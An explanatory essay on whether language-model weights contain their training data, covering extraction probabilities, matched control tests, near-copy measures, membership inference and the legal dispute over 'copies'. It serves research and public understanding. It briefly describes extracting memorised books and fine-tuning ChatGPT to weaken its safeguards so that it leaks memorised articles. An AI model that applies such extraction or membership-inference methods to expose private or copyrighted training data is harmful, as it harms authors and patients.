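# When do model weights count as containing their training data?

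## What would it mean for weights to contain data?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of web pages, books and other text, which produces a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The finished program needs this file but not the text. Yet some models can write out long stretches of their training data from a prompt of a few words, in at least one case a whole novel, so people disagree about whether the file contains the data. The answer matters to authors, patients and customers whose books or records were used in training, and to anyone who must decide who may copy the file and how closely to guard it.

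### Weights, tokens and training

Weights are easiest to understand in a small model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of how developers use copyrighted works, starts with a formula that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, where 2 and 5,000 are the parameters. A computer compares the formula's predictions with past records and adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, ending perhaps at sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. Last March's sales figure may be one of the records that helped set the 50, but nobody would expect to find that figure in it.

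A language model is the same kind of object on a much larger scale. Its formula is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers, and it has billions of parameters. Writing to the Copyright Office about Llama 3, whose models have 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, Meta (2024) defined parameters as the numeric values that determine the model's behaviour. Because the network works on numbers, software first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary.

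Training begins with random weights, so the network's output is at first nonsense. The network predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". The adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Another training passage might open "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", which would raise the probability of "sights" in the same position, partly at the expense of "people". After trillions of tokens, the weights combine the often conflicting adjustments from all these passages. Developers often then train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, a stage they call fine-tuning.

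Training is meant to find patterns that hold across many texts. But it scores the network only on how well it predicts the next token, and the network can improve its predictions by learning English grammar or the exact wording of one novel. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that nothing in the process seems to restrict it to a particular level of abstraction.

### Weights, decoding and the product around them

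In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and law professor James Grimmelmann describe the finished model as a mathematical function, f: Vʲ → P(V). V is the vocabulary, Vʲ is a sequence of j tokens, and P(V) is a list that gives every token a probability of coming next. The weights determine the list. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

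The same lists determine the probability of any longer passage. It is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the probability of one token given the prompt and everything before that token. If a passage has fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, a program that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will produce the whole passage about 60 per cent of the time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the chance drops to about one in 200. Ordinary prose could continue in several ways after almost every token, so the chance of producing a given fifty-token passage is so small that no one would ever see the same one twice.

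Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when training has encoded that specific passage in its weights, which shows up as an unusually high probability for the passage. The Copyright Office cites a small demonstration by Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the word "green" had a probability of 20 per cent, and each later word had a probability above 90 per cent. Seeing the sentence many times in training would make "sleep" a likely word after "ideas", whereas general knowledge of English would not.

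The function outputs probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks a token from them. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output each time, though a change of hardware or numerical precision can alter which token ranks first. Most products instead pick at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often, so with identical weights "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

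Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which breaks off in the middle of a name. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At each step the novel's own next token was far more probable than any alternative, so the output was verbatim text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Random sampling would probably have produced much the same text, because the alternatives had so little probability combined. For a passage that is less strongly memorized, the choice of decoding rule could determine whether it ever appears in the output.

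Most people don't use the bare model but a production system such as ChatGPT or Claude, in which other software may screen the prompt and filter the answer, for instance by checking it against a database of copyrighted works. A filter that blocked every line of *Harry Potter* would not change the weights or their probabilities, so a chatbot's refusal is poor evidence about the weights behind it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, chooses the decoding rule and has no output filter unless they add one.

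### Why a weights file is unlike a database

A database stores each record at an address, so its operator can look up, correct or delete one record without changing the others. Similarly, a technician could point to the particular 1s and 0s on a disk that make up an ordinary text file.

A weights file has no separate place for each training passage. Each passage shifts a great many weights, which also take their values from many other passages, and the network uses those same weights for questions about cooking, French verbs and children's novels. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which the Copyright Office quotes, warns that changing one parameter affects the behaviour of all the others. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build and train these models typically don't know what information a model has retained, or where.

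The lack of an address concerns how the file holds information and leaves open whether it holds a given passage. Lemley and Cooper add that although the format differs from a database, researchers can rigorously relate a model's behaviour to that of a "stochastic lookup table", which returns different entries with different probabilities. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so a model that answers "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" with a page of Rowling returns the same page every time, as an ordinary lookup table would.

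### Four senses of "contain"

A person who claims that some weights contain a record might mean any of four things:

- The model can reproduce the record exactly.
- The model can reproduce it nearly, with a few differences. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 continuing one of its articles for several paragraphs, with "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had printed "its signature yellow cabs".
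- The model reveals that the record was in the training data, even if nobody can get the text out. Researchers call the attempt to find this out membership inference.
- The record influenced the weights in some way, so that they would have been different without it.

The answers can differ for a single record. According to Meta's letter, the Mayo Clinic in Arizona fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on a large set of radiation-oncology patient records, using its own machines so that no patient data left a secure network. A hospital could do the same with its correspondence, including a letter in which a woman describes her symptoms after radiotherapy. Training would adjust the weights to predict the letter's words, so the letter would influence them. But given its first two lines, the model may well continue with a believable letter from a nonexistent patient, with other symptoms and another doctor.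 In that case, the model would not have reproduced her letter, either exactly or nearly.

The model may still compromise her privacy, even if it never outputs a sentence of the letter. Someone who already has a copy could check how much probability the model assigns to the letter's words, and compare that with the results for similar letters the hospital never used. If hers stands out, that person has grounds to believe that she was a patient in that department, which could be the fact she wanted to keep private.

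Conversely, a model's exact reproduction of words from a record does not always show that the record supplied them. Suppose the letter quotes the line that the hospital prints at the foot of every appointment notice. The model will reproduce that line exactly, and would do so even if her letter had never been in the data. The four senses are therefore not simply degrees of one thing.

A real novel shows a similar split. Court findings establish that Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the book's opening sentences, trying prompts of several lengths, and never got a near-verbatim copy of what follows. The model instead produced new prose in a similar voice, whose narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt, so they clearly came from some training text, perhaps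 the novel or reviews of it. A prompt that Lemley and Cooper didn't try might have come closer to reproducing the book.

Influence alone is a very loose standard. Practically every record used in training meets it, in the way that last March's sales figure is "in" the 50. It also covers outputs that copy nothing. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, made with the image generator DALL·E 3. Pictures of Vader must have shaped the model, but there was no existing picture of that scene to copy, and Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count the result as memorisation.

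### What developers and researchers have said

The dispute over these words became public when the Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. Google told the Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens, and called the opposite view a common misperception. Anthropic (2023) wrote that parameters, "not the content itself, compose the model", and that these parameters are unprotectable facts.

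Each company qualified its position. Anthropic accepted that a model can memorise portions of its training data "in more limited circumstances", and said that it removes duplicates from the data and filters outputs to inhibit this. OpenAI accepted that a model may on rare occasions output a verbatim excerpt, and called this "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited research estimating that one model had memorised about one per cent of its training data. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that one per cent may not be trivial, because the training set held over 200 million documents.

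OpenAI has since restated its view more strongly. *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) calls the company's models "learning machines, not databases" and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has learned from long study but does not keep the materials in her head. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), a response to the British government, OpenAI wrote that models "do not store works", and also that nobody can currently make a model "forget" the patterns it learned from a piece of data. From this it argued that a copyright owner's opt-out should apply only to future training. The two statements are compatible if "store" means keeping reproducible text and "patterns" means influence, but they are hard to reconcile if "store" is read more broadly.

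Researchers who study memorisation object to the word "patterns". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a pattern can be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between, and that at the specific end "the pattern is the memorized training data". On their account, every large generative model memorises some of its training data during training. Lemley and Cooper likewise treat successful extraction, which means getting a model to output text it has memorised, as evidence that the weights already encoded that text in some form. Mark Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright suits, so this reading of the science is not limited to plaintiffs. He and Cooper are much more hesitant about whether encoded text amounts to a "copy" in law.

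Both sides agree that training inputs "influence the outputs", as Anthropic itself wrote, and that models sometimes reproduce text. They disagree about how often that happens, and about whether a reproduced passage was already in the weights or was created only when someone prompted for it.

The economist Tyler Cowen used a joke about the *Times* lawsuit to argue that the prompt, not the model, supplies the text. If someone measures a toothpick from exactly the right point, in exactly the right unit, and converts the length into binary and then into English, the result can be any message, including the day's lead article. By the newspaper's logic, he wrote, it should sue the toothpick company. In his example, though, the measuring instructions contain the entire article and the toothpick contributes nothing. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is not neutral in this way, because it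 produces some outputs far more readily than others. The prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" is a few tokens long and contains almost none of the text that followed it. Cowen's comparison fits better when the prompt includes most of a chapter and asks for the last line, or when any competent reader could have guessed the continuation.

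## When does a model's output prove that a passage is stored in it?

A model that outputs a passage from its training data may have memorised it, copied it from the prompt, or predicted it from general patterns in language. Researchers have devised several tests since 2019 to distinguish these explanations, but some well-known claims about memorisation rely on tests that can't distinguish them.

### From planted secrets to extraction probabilities

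One way to rule out guessing is to plant random text in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added a sentence such as "The random number is", followed by random digits, to a language model's training data. After training, they ranked the planted number against all numbers of the same length by the probability the model assigned to each. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and a model that hadn't memorised the sentence would be no more likely to favour the planted one than any other. Their score, called exposure, is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank). A number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. The method requires control over the training data, so a novelist can't use it to find out whether a finished model has memorised her book.

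In 2021 Carlini and another group of colleagues attacked a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They called a string extractable if there is some prompt for which it is the model's most probable output of that length. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recount in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), any string can meet this definition, because a model may repeat a string given to it in a prompt such as "Repeat the following sentence". Carlini's group knew this, so they used only short prompts. They still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over, which a model will continue whether or not it has seen that exact text. So they kept only outputs to which GPT-2 gave an unexpectedly high probability, compared with a smaller model's probability or with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the text.

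Most later studies start with a passage that researchers know, or strongly suspect, was in the training data. They split it into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, and check whether greedy decoding produces the suffix exactly. Developers routinely report the results when they release a model, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). Prefixes have ranged from 32 to 500 tokens, and the usual suffix is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that most of this work counts only exact matches, although a model may also have memorised a near-copy.

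Greedy decoding either reproduces a passage or doesn't, and a failure can mislead because the model may still produce the passage under random sampling. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The next 36 tokens of output matched the passage. At the 37th, the passage's token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the passage. With the correct token in that position, every remaining token of the passage would have ranked first. Under random sampling, the model produces the whole suffix 16.2 per cent of the time.

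Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with an extraction probability, p, which is the product of the suffix's token probabilities under a stated decoding rule. A common rule is top-k sampling with k = 40, which ignores all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A researcher can find p without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each suffix token. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of product for models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

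If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure of at least one success, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The Pythia passage needs 17 attempts, while a passage with p = 0.001 needs about 3,000. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched it.

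Successful extractions tend to cluster on the same prefixes. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 ten times on each prefix. Only 1.8 per cent of prefixes yielded the true next 50 tokens at least once, but those that did yielded them about seven times out of ten.

This leaves open how large p has to be to count as evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.1 per cent, or an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. They called this conservative, but whether it is depends on the probability the same model would give to similar text it had never seen.

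### Ruling out a good guess

Cooper and colleagues turn that question into a formal test. They begin with a deliberately silly example, in which they told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chatbot version of an open model, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. It repeated 70.1 per cent of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6 per cent of openings from articles written after its training ended, so the first figure is not evidence of memorisation, even though it might look like large-scale extraction on its own.

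The general method is a matched comparison, which they carry out as what statisticians call a conformal test:

1. Collect the passages to be tested, and N control passages that resemble them in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen.
2. Choose the model, the prompts, the decoding rule, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any results.
3. Score every passage in the same way, for instance by the probability of its suffix.
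4. For each tested passage, compute a p-value (not to be confused with the probability p above): (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorisation only if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

The guarantee holds because an unseen passage's score is one more draw from the same pool as the controls, so it is equally likely to land at any rank among the N + 1 scores. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a passage has to score above the fifth-highest control, which an unseen passage will do about once in a thousand times. The rate applies to each passage separately, so anyone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false positives. A rate below one in 5,001 requires more than 5,000 controls.

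Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023, which the model had trained on, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the controls. This false-positive rate accounts for about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions, but the comparison doesn't identify which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 per cent. The remaining false positives came from a single control passage that reused text from before the cutoff.

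The contrast is sharper when the test uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false positives, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation for 2.64 per cent of the training passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.06 per cent with 10-token suffixes, even though the longer suffixes produced far fewer matches.

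A single book isn't a random sample from a larger set of texts, so researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author. They paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama's training data, with Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. They scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout both books with Llama 3.1 70B and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove quotations. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeats lines from Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Across four pairs of books, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Each threshold is the maximum from one control book, so the method doesn't give a false-positive rate.

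A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage is an average of about 38 per cent per token, and no passage of Brown's new prose had a higher probability. The 2025 threshold of 0.1 per cent is eighteen orders of magnitude above 10⁻²¹, so it was very conservative for novels.

A passage whose probability only just exceeds 10⁻²¹ would never appear in practice. Having a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractably memorized" for passages that exceed the threshold and can also be extracted in a realistic number of attempts. In *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, 68.5 per cent of the text exceeded its threshold, but only 12.3 per cent could be extracted within 100,000 attempts.

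The test depends on how closely the controls match the tested passages. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses real memorisation. The threshold is too low, and the test produces false positives, if the controls are harder to predict for some reason other than being absent from the training data. Sometimes no good match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a claim about the existing ones has to rest on a looser comparison, perhaps with other detective fiction.

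Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that models can complete text verbatim without having trained on it, which would make extraction poor evidence that the text is stored in the model. Cooper and colleagues reply that this work did not exclude near-copies of training data from the text it treated as unseen. A model that completes a famous line of the US Constitution was very likely trained on some version of it, even if one exact version was missing from the data.

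### Prompts that give the answer away

Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024. A program searches for a short prompt, which can be gibberish, that makes the model output a target sentence. The adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the target divided by the number in the shortest prompt found. If the ratio is above 1, the sentence counts as memorised. The reasoning is that the model must contain whatever information the shorter prompt leaves out.

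Cooper and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, and the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 could not have memorised this remark, but the search still found a 22-token prompt for its 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but the ratio can't show that it did.

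This is only one counterexample, and Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the success rule to get it. They accepted a prompt if the target's tokens had an average probability of at least 90 per cent, because the released code was unreliable. In 11 of their 16 runs, it reported success for a prompt that failed to produce the target. Schwarzschild's group had run its own controls, using random strings of tokens and recent news sentences, and never saw a ratio above 1. But it ran them only on Pythia models, not on the models behind its main results, and neither kind of control much resembles a famous quotation.

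One problem is that the search can put the answer into the prompt. Along with gibberish, the Brunson prompt contained "worst", "THEN go do" and "possible scenario", which all appear in his sentence, apart from the capitals.

Leakage can also happen in human-readable prompts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Xinyue Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three leading models, then prompted them with detailed plot summaries of short excerpts from books and generated 100 outputs per excerpt. They marked every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book, and reported that these runs covered up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) rejects that figure as a measure of memorisation, because five words are far too few and the summaries supply names, events and distinctive phrases in the right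 order. Liu and colleagues did discard any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt. But a model given a summary that mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip "down to the marsh" can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised any of the book.

Some of the study's own numbers support the criticism. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no output contained a matching run of more than 20 words from its own excerpt. When the group fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4 per cent, which they described as near zero. Cooper objects that they can't treat the same figure as near zero in a control and as a fifth of a book elsewhere. The whole procedure still needs to be run on books that came out after the models were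 trained. No plot summary could account for the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, and Cooper accepts them as real extraction.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

Passing any of these tests is evidence that a passage is memorised, but a passage that fails may still be in the weights and not be extractable with that prompt and decoding rule. Lemley and Cooper make this point about *Sandman Slim*, which they couldn't extract from Llama 3.1 70B. They write that memorised text is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it or prove it is there.

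Changing the extraction method often recovers more text. Beam search, for example, keeps many candidate continuations at once and extends the most promising ones instead of sampling at random. Cooper and colleagues used it on *The Da Vinci Code*. With about as much compute as 20 random attempts per passage, it recovered some text that random sampling would not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

Chatbots are an even clearer case, because standard tests tend to extract little from a model trained to hold conversations. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken that training. The altered model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had already memorised. If a developer reports that one per cent of tested passages came out, that figure is therefore a minimum, obtained with only one way of prompting.

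### Does the prompt supply the text?

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that even when a passage meets every criterion, this doesn't establish that the model holds a copy of it. A PDF reader can open any PDF without knowing what the document says, but an extraction experiment, they point out, usually begins with someone who already has the book, takes prompts from it and checks the output against it, as in tests on *The Great Gatsby*. They compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which an expert could do with prior knowledge, invasive techniques and enough effort. They also compare it to research that used brain scans to reconstruct pictures people were looking at. The software had trained on natural images and filled in what the scans lacked, and nobody concludes that the brain contained a copy of the picture.

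Lemley and Cooper answer that prompts and prior knowledge affect when memorised text becomes visible, not whether training put it there. They also think the brain-scan comparison fails, because in a brain scan a separate program draws the picture from an indirect trace, whereas in extraction the model under study writes the text itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already put the argument as "There is nowhere else it could be," a line that the 2025 study of books quotes.

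The two sides are closer on the facts than this suggests. Haviv and colleagues accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, and even that it "holds data from which an infringing copy might be extracted". They object mainly to the word "copy". Hayes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction in a footnote, saying that models don't contain "bitwise or code-wise copies" of training data but can sometimes be made to generate very close ones. The remaining factual question is how much of the output comes from the prompt and the procedure, and how much comes from the weights.

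We can calculate how much information a prompt can carry. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A 50-token prompt carries at most about 850 bits.

A novel takes far more bits to specify. The first *Harry Potter* book is just over 100,000 tokens long, according to Cooper. The number of bits needed depends on how well a model that hasn't seen the book can predict its prose, and the matched comparison gives a rough estimate. The most predictable 50 tokens of Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a probability of at most 10⁻²¹, so specifying them would take at least 70 more bits. If all of *Harry Potter* were that predictable, its 2,000 stretches of 50 tokens would still need about 140,000 bits, more than 160 times what the prompt can hold. (A model given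 a whole chapter as context would predict the text somewhat better than one given 50 tokens, but hardly 160 times better.) Yet Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the entire book from its first few words. The decoding program is the same for every book, so the missing information has to come from the weights.

Haviv and colleagues are right that the experimenter contributes information too. A person who repeats a prompt until the right text appears, and recognises it, adds log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the chance of getting the text on each try. That is under 3 bits for the Pythia passage, with its 16.2 per cent chance, and about 10 bits when p = 0.001. In a novel like Brown's, even the easiest unseen stretch takes 70 bits. If the passage comes from such a novel and p = 0.001, the experimenter has supplied 10 of those bits, and the model's specific knowledge of the passage accounts for at least 60.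 At p = 10⁻²¹ the experimenter supplies all 70, leaving none to attribute to memorisation. This is the matched comparison expressed in bits, where each factor of ten above the bar equals about 3.3 bits.

The same count explains how Brunson's sentence passed the compression test. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token of a freely chosen prompt can carry about 15 bits, and 22 tokens can carry about 330. An ordinary English sentence of 23 tokens, at perhaps 4 bits a token for a good model, needs fewer than 100. So although the prompt was shorter than the sentence in tokens, it could carry more than enough information to specify the sentence.

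Haviv and colleagues also mention an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key, and doubt that it counts as a copy. A typical key is 256 bits long, too short to hold the document, so the information is in the file. Whether a file that nobody can open should count as a copy is a separate, legal question. In the model's case, though, the key is the opening words of *Harry Potter*, which anyone can type.

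Their objection is stronger when researchers recover a book piece by piece. If they prompt the model for each 50-token suffix with the genuine prefix, the prompts together contain nearly the whole book. Each success still shows that one suffix was in the weights, because its prompt didn't include it, but only someone who already had the book could assemble the pieces this way. The argument that the text could be nowhere but the weights works only for a model running without outside sources. A production system that can search the web may be copying from a page it just fetched.

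## Do near-copies and paraphrases count?

GitHub's Copilot, a program that completes computer code, has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested this setting in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They gave Copilot the first lines of a well-known function from the video game *Quake* that quickly computes an inverse square root, and Copilot did not continue. When they translated the variable names into French, changing "number" to "nombre", Copilot completed the function in the same style. Its output included the constant 0x5f3759df, which a programmer who had never seen the function would be very unlikely to come up with. The model had clearly memorised the function, but a test that requires an exact match would record no extraction.

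Near-copies also appear without any trick in the prompt. Ippolito and colleagues ran GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with a decoding program that prevents exact copying. Before adding a token, the program checks whether it would complete a ten-token run that occurs at least ten times in the training data, and if so picks another. The models still sometimes produced text that a reader would take for the original, with a misspelling, a changed space or "&" in place of "and". In tests without the block, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. They judged closeness with BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between two texts, and chose the cut-off by looking at examples. They warn that this rule may miss near-copies and accept some outputs that a person wouldn't call copies.

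### Counting edits

Edit counts are easier to interpret than BLEU scores, and two are common. The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into the other.

Suppose a model continues *The Great Gatsby* and drops the comma from "So we beat on, boats against the current". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the first eight tokens line up like this:

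| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | So | we | beat | on | , | boats | against | the |
| Output | So | we | beat | on | boats | against | the | current |

The Hamming distance is 4, because every token after the missing comma has moved up one place. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because it counts only two edits, deleting the comma and adding "current" at the end. In a 50-token suffix, the same omission could produce a Hamming distance of 46, while the Levenshtein distance would still be 2. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* therefore relies mainly on Levenshtein distance, and counts a 50-token output as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the training text.

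### Adding up the near-copies

With greedy decoding there is only one output to check. With random sampling, a model might produce any of many near-copies, so the near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of all their probabilities:

p(near-verbatim) = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over every v within ε edits of the true suffix

If ε is 0, the sum has a single term, the ordinary extraction probability.

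The paper's example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model. The exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, with probability 0.1477, so a test for an exact greedy match fails. A third version has a probability of 0.0671. The three versions have a combined probability of 0.3579, so the model produces one of them in more than a third of attempts, compared with about a seventh for the exact text alone.

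Finding the full sum is much harder. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants with at most one substitution, and about 1.25 trillion with at most two. Nearly all of them are nonsense, such as a sentence with "jazz" in place of "the", but a program that enumerated them would still have to score each one. Sampling avoids this, but estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10 per cent of that value takes about 100,000 outputs for a single passage.

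Constrained beam search takes much less computation. It extends each of the 20 most probable partial outputs with its 40 most probable next tokens, keeps the best 20 of the resulting candidates (up to 800), and repeats. After the last token, it checks all the candidates, discards those more than five edits from the true suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Each probability is exact under the chosen decoding rule, and the search can miss near-copies but can't overcount them, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy. For the *Gatsby* passage, this bound is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix.

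Memorised text stays close to the path that beam search explores, so the search can keep enough near-copies for the bound to be useful. A 50-token output with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine tokens, because any token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten halvings bring the total below 0.001. On one passage where the researchers also drew thousands of samples, the bound was 89 per cent of the sampled estimate.

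They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, with a minimum probability of 0.001. The share of extractable passages rose from 1.42 per cent for exact matches to 2.57 per cent with up to five edits. The search misses some exact matches, and the exact-match share is 1.61 per cent when calculated directly. Nearly one passage in a hundred is therefore detected only by a near-verbatim test. To check whether looser matching let in coincidences, they ran the same test on 5,000 passages from articles written after the training cutoff. It flagged five across three sizes of OLMo 2, and they traced all five to boilerplate or to text that was on Wikipedia before the cutoff.

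Counting near-copies can have a much larger effect for a famous book. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby* passed the threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. In one passage, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the model produced a near-copy at least 78 per cent of the time.

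Such differences may come from other editions of the novel in the training data. If so, the model could be reproducing one edition perfectly while the researcher checks it against another. Cooper and colleagues therefore say that a near-verbatim match, even after a matched comparison, is evidence that the model memorised some close version of a passage, but not necessarily that exact wording. The distinction hardly matters for most purposes. By their figures, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would yield within 100,000 attempts rises from 12.3 per cent to 18.7 per cent when near-copies count.

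No single edit limit works for every kind of text. Changing five dashes leaves a page of Fitzgerald intact, but five wrong digits could ruin a list of telephone numbers. A strict limit, however, could reject the French version of the *Quake* function even though it contains the whole algorithm.

### Passages assembled from altered copies

Training data is full of near-copies too, and a model can combine what it learns from them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) call this mosaic memory in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated artificial 100-token passages and tossed a coin to decide whether to include each one in further training of four small models. They included each chosen passage once in its original form, along with a set of altered copies. They then measured how well a membership test could distinguish included passages from excluded ones, and worked out how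 many exact copies would have had the same effect. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy is worth 0.6 of an exact copy.

Copies with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced were worth 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, they were worth 0.13 to 0.19. In one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, copies with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens were worth 0.83. When the researchers scattered the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data, the value fell to 0.48, so the model must have been connecting pieces across the inserted tokens.

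These results make it harder to say which document a memorised passage came from. Wikipedia's articles on French communes follow almost the same template, with the name and a few details changed. A model that has read thousands of them may reproduce a sentence from one article mainly because of the others. Its weights then hold the sentence, but it would be misleading to credit the one article with putting it there. (The experiment doesn't show that a model can memorise a passage it has never seen whole, because the original was always among the copies.)

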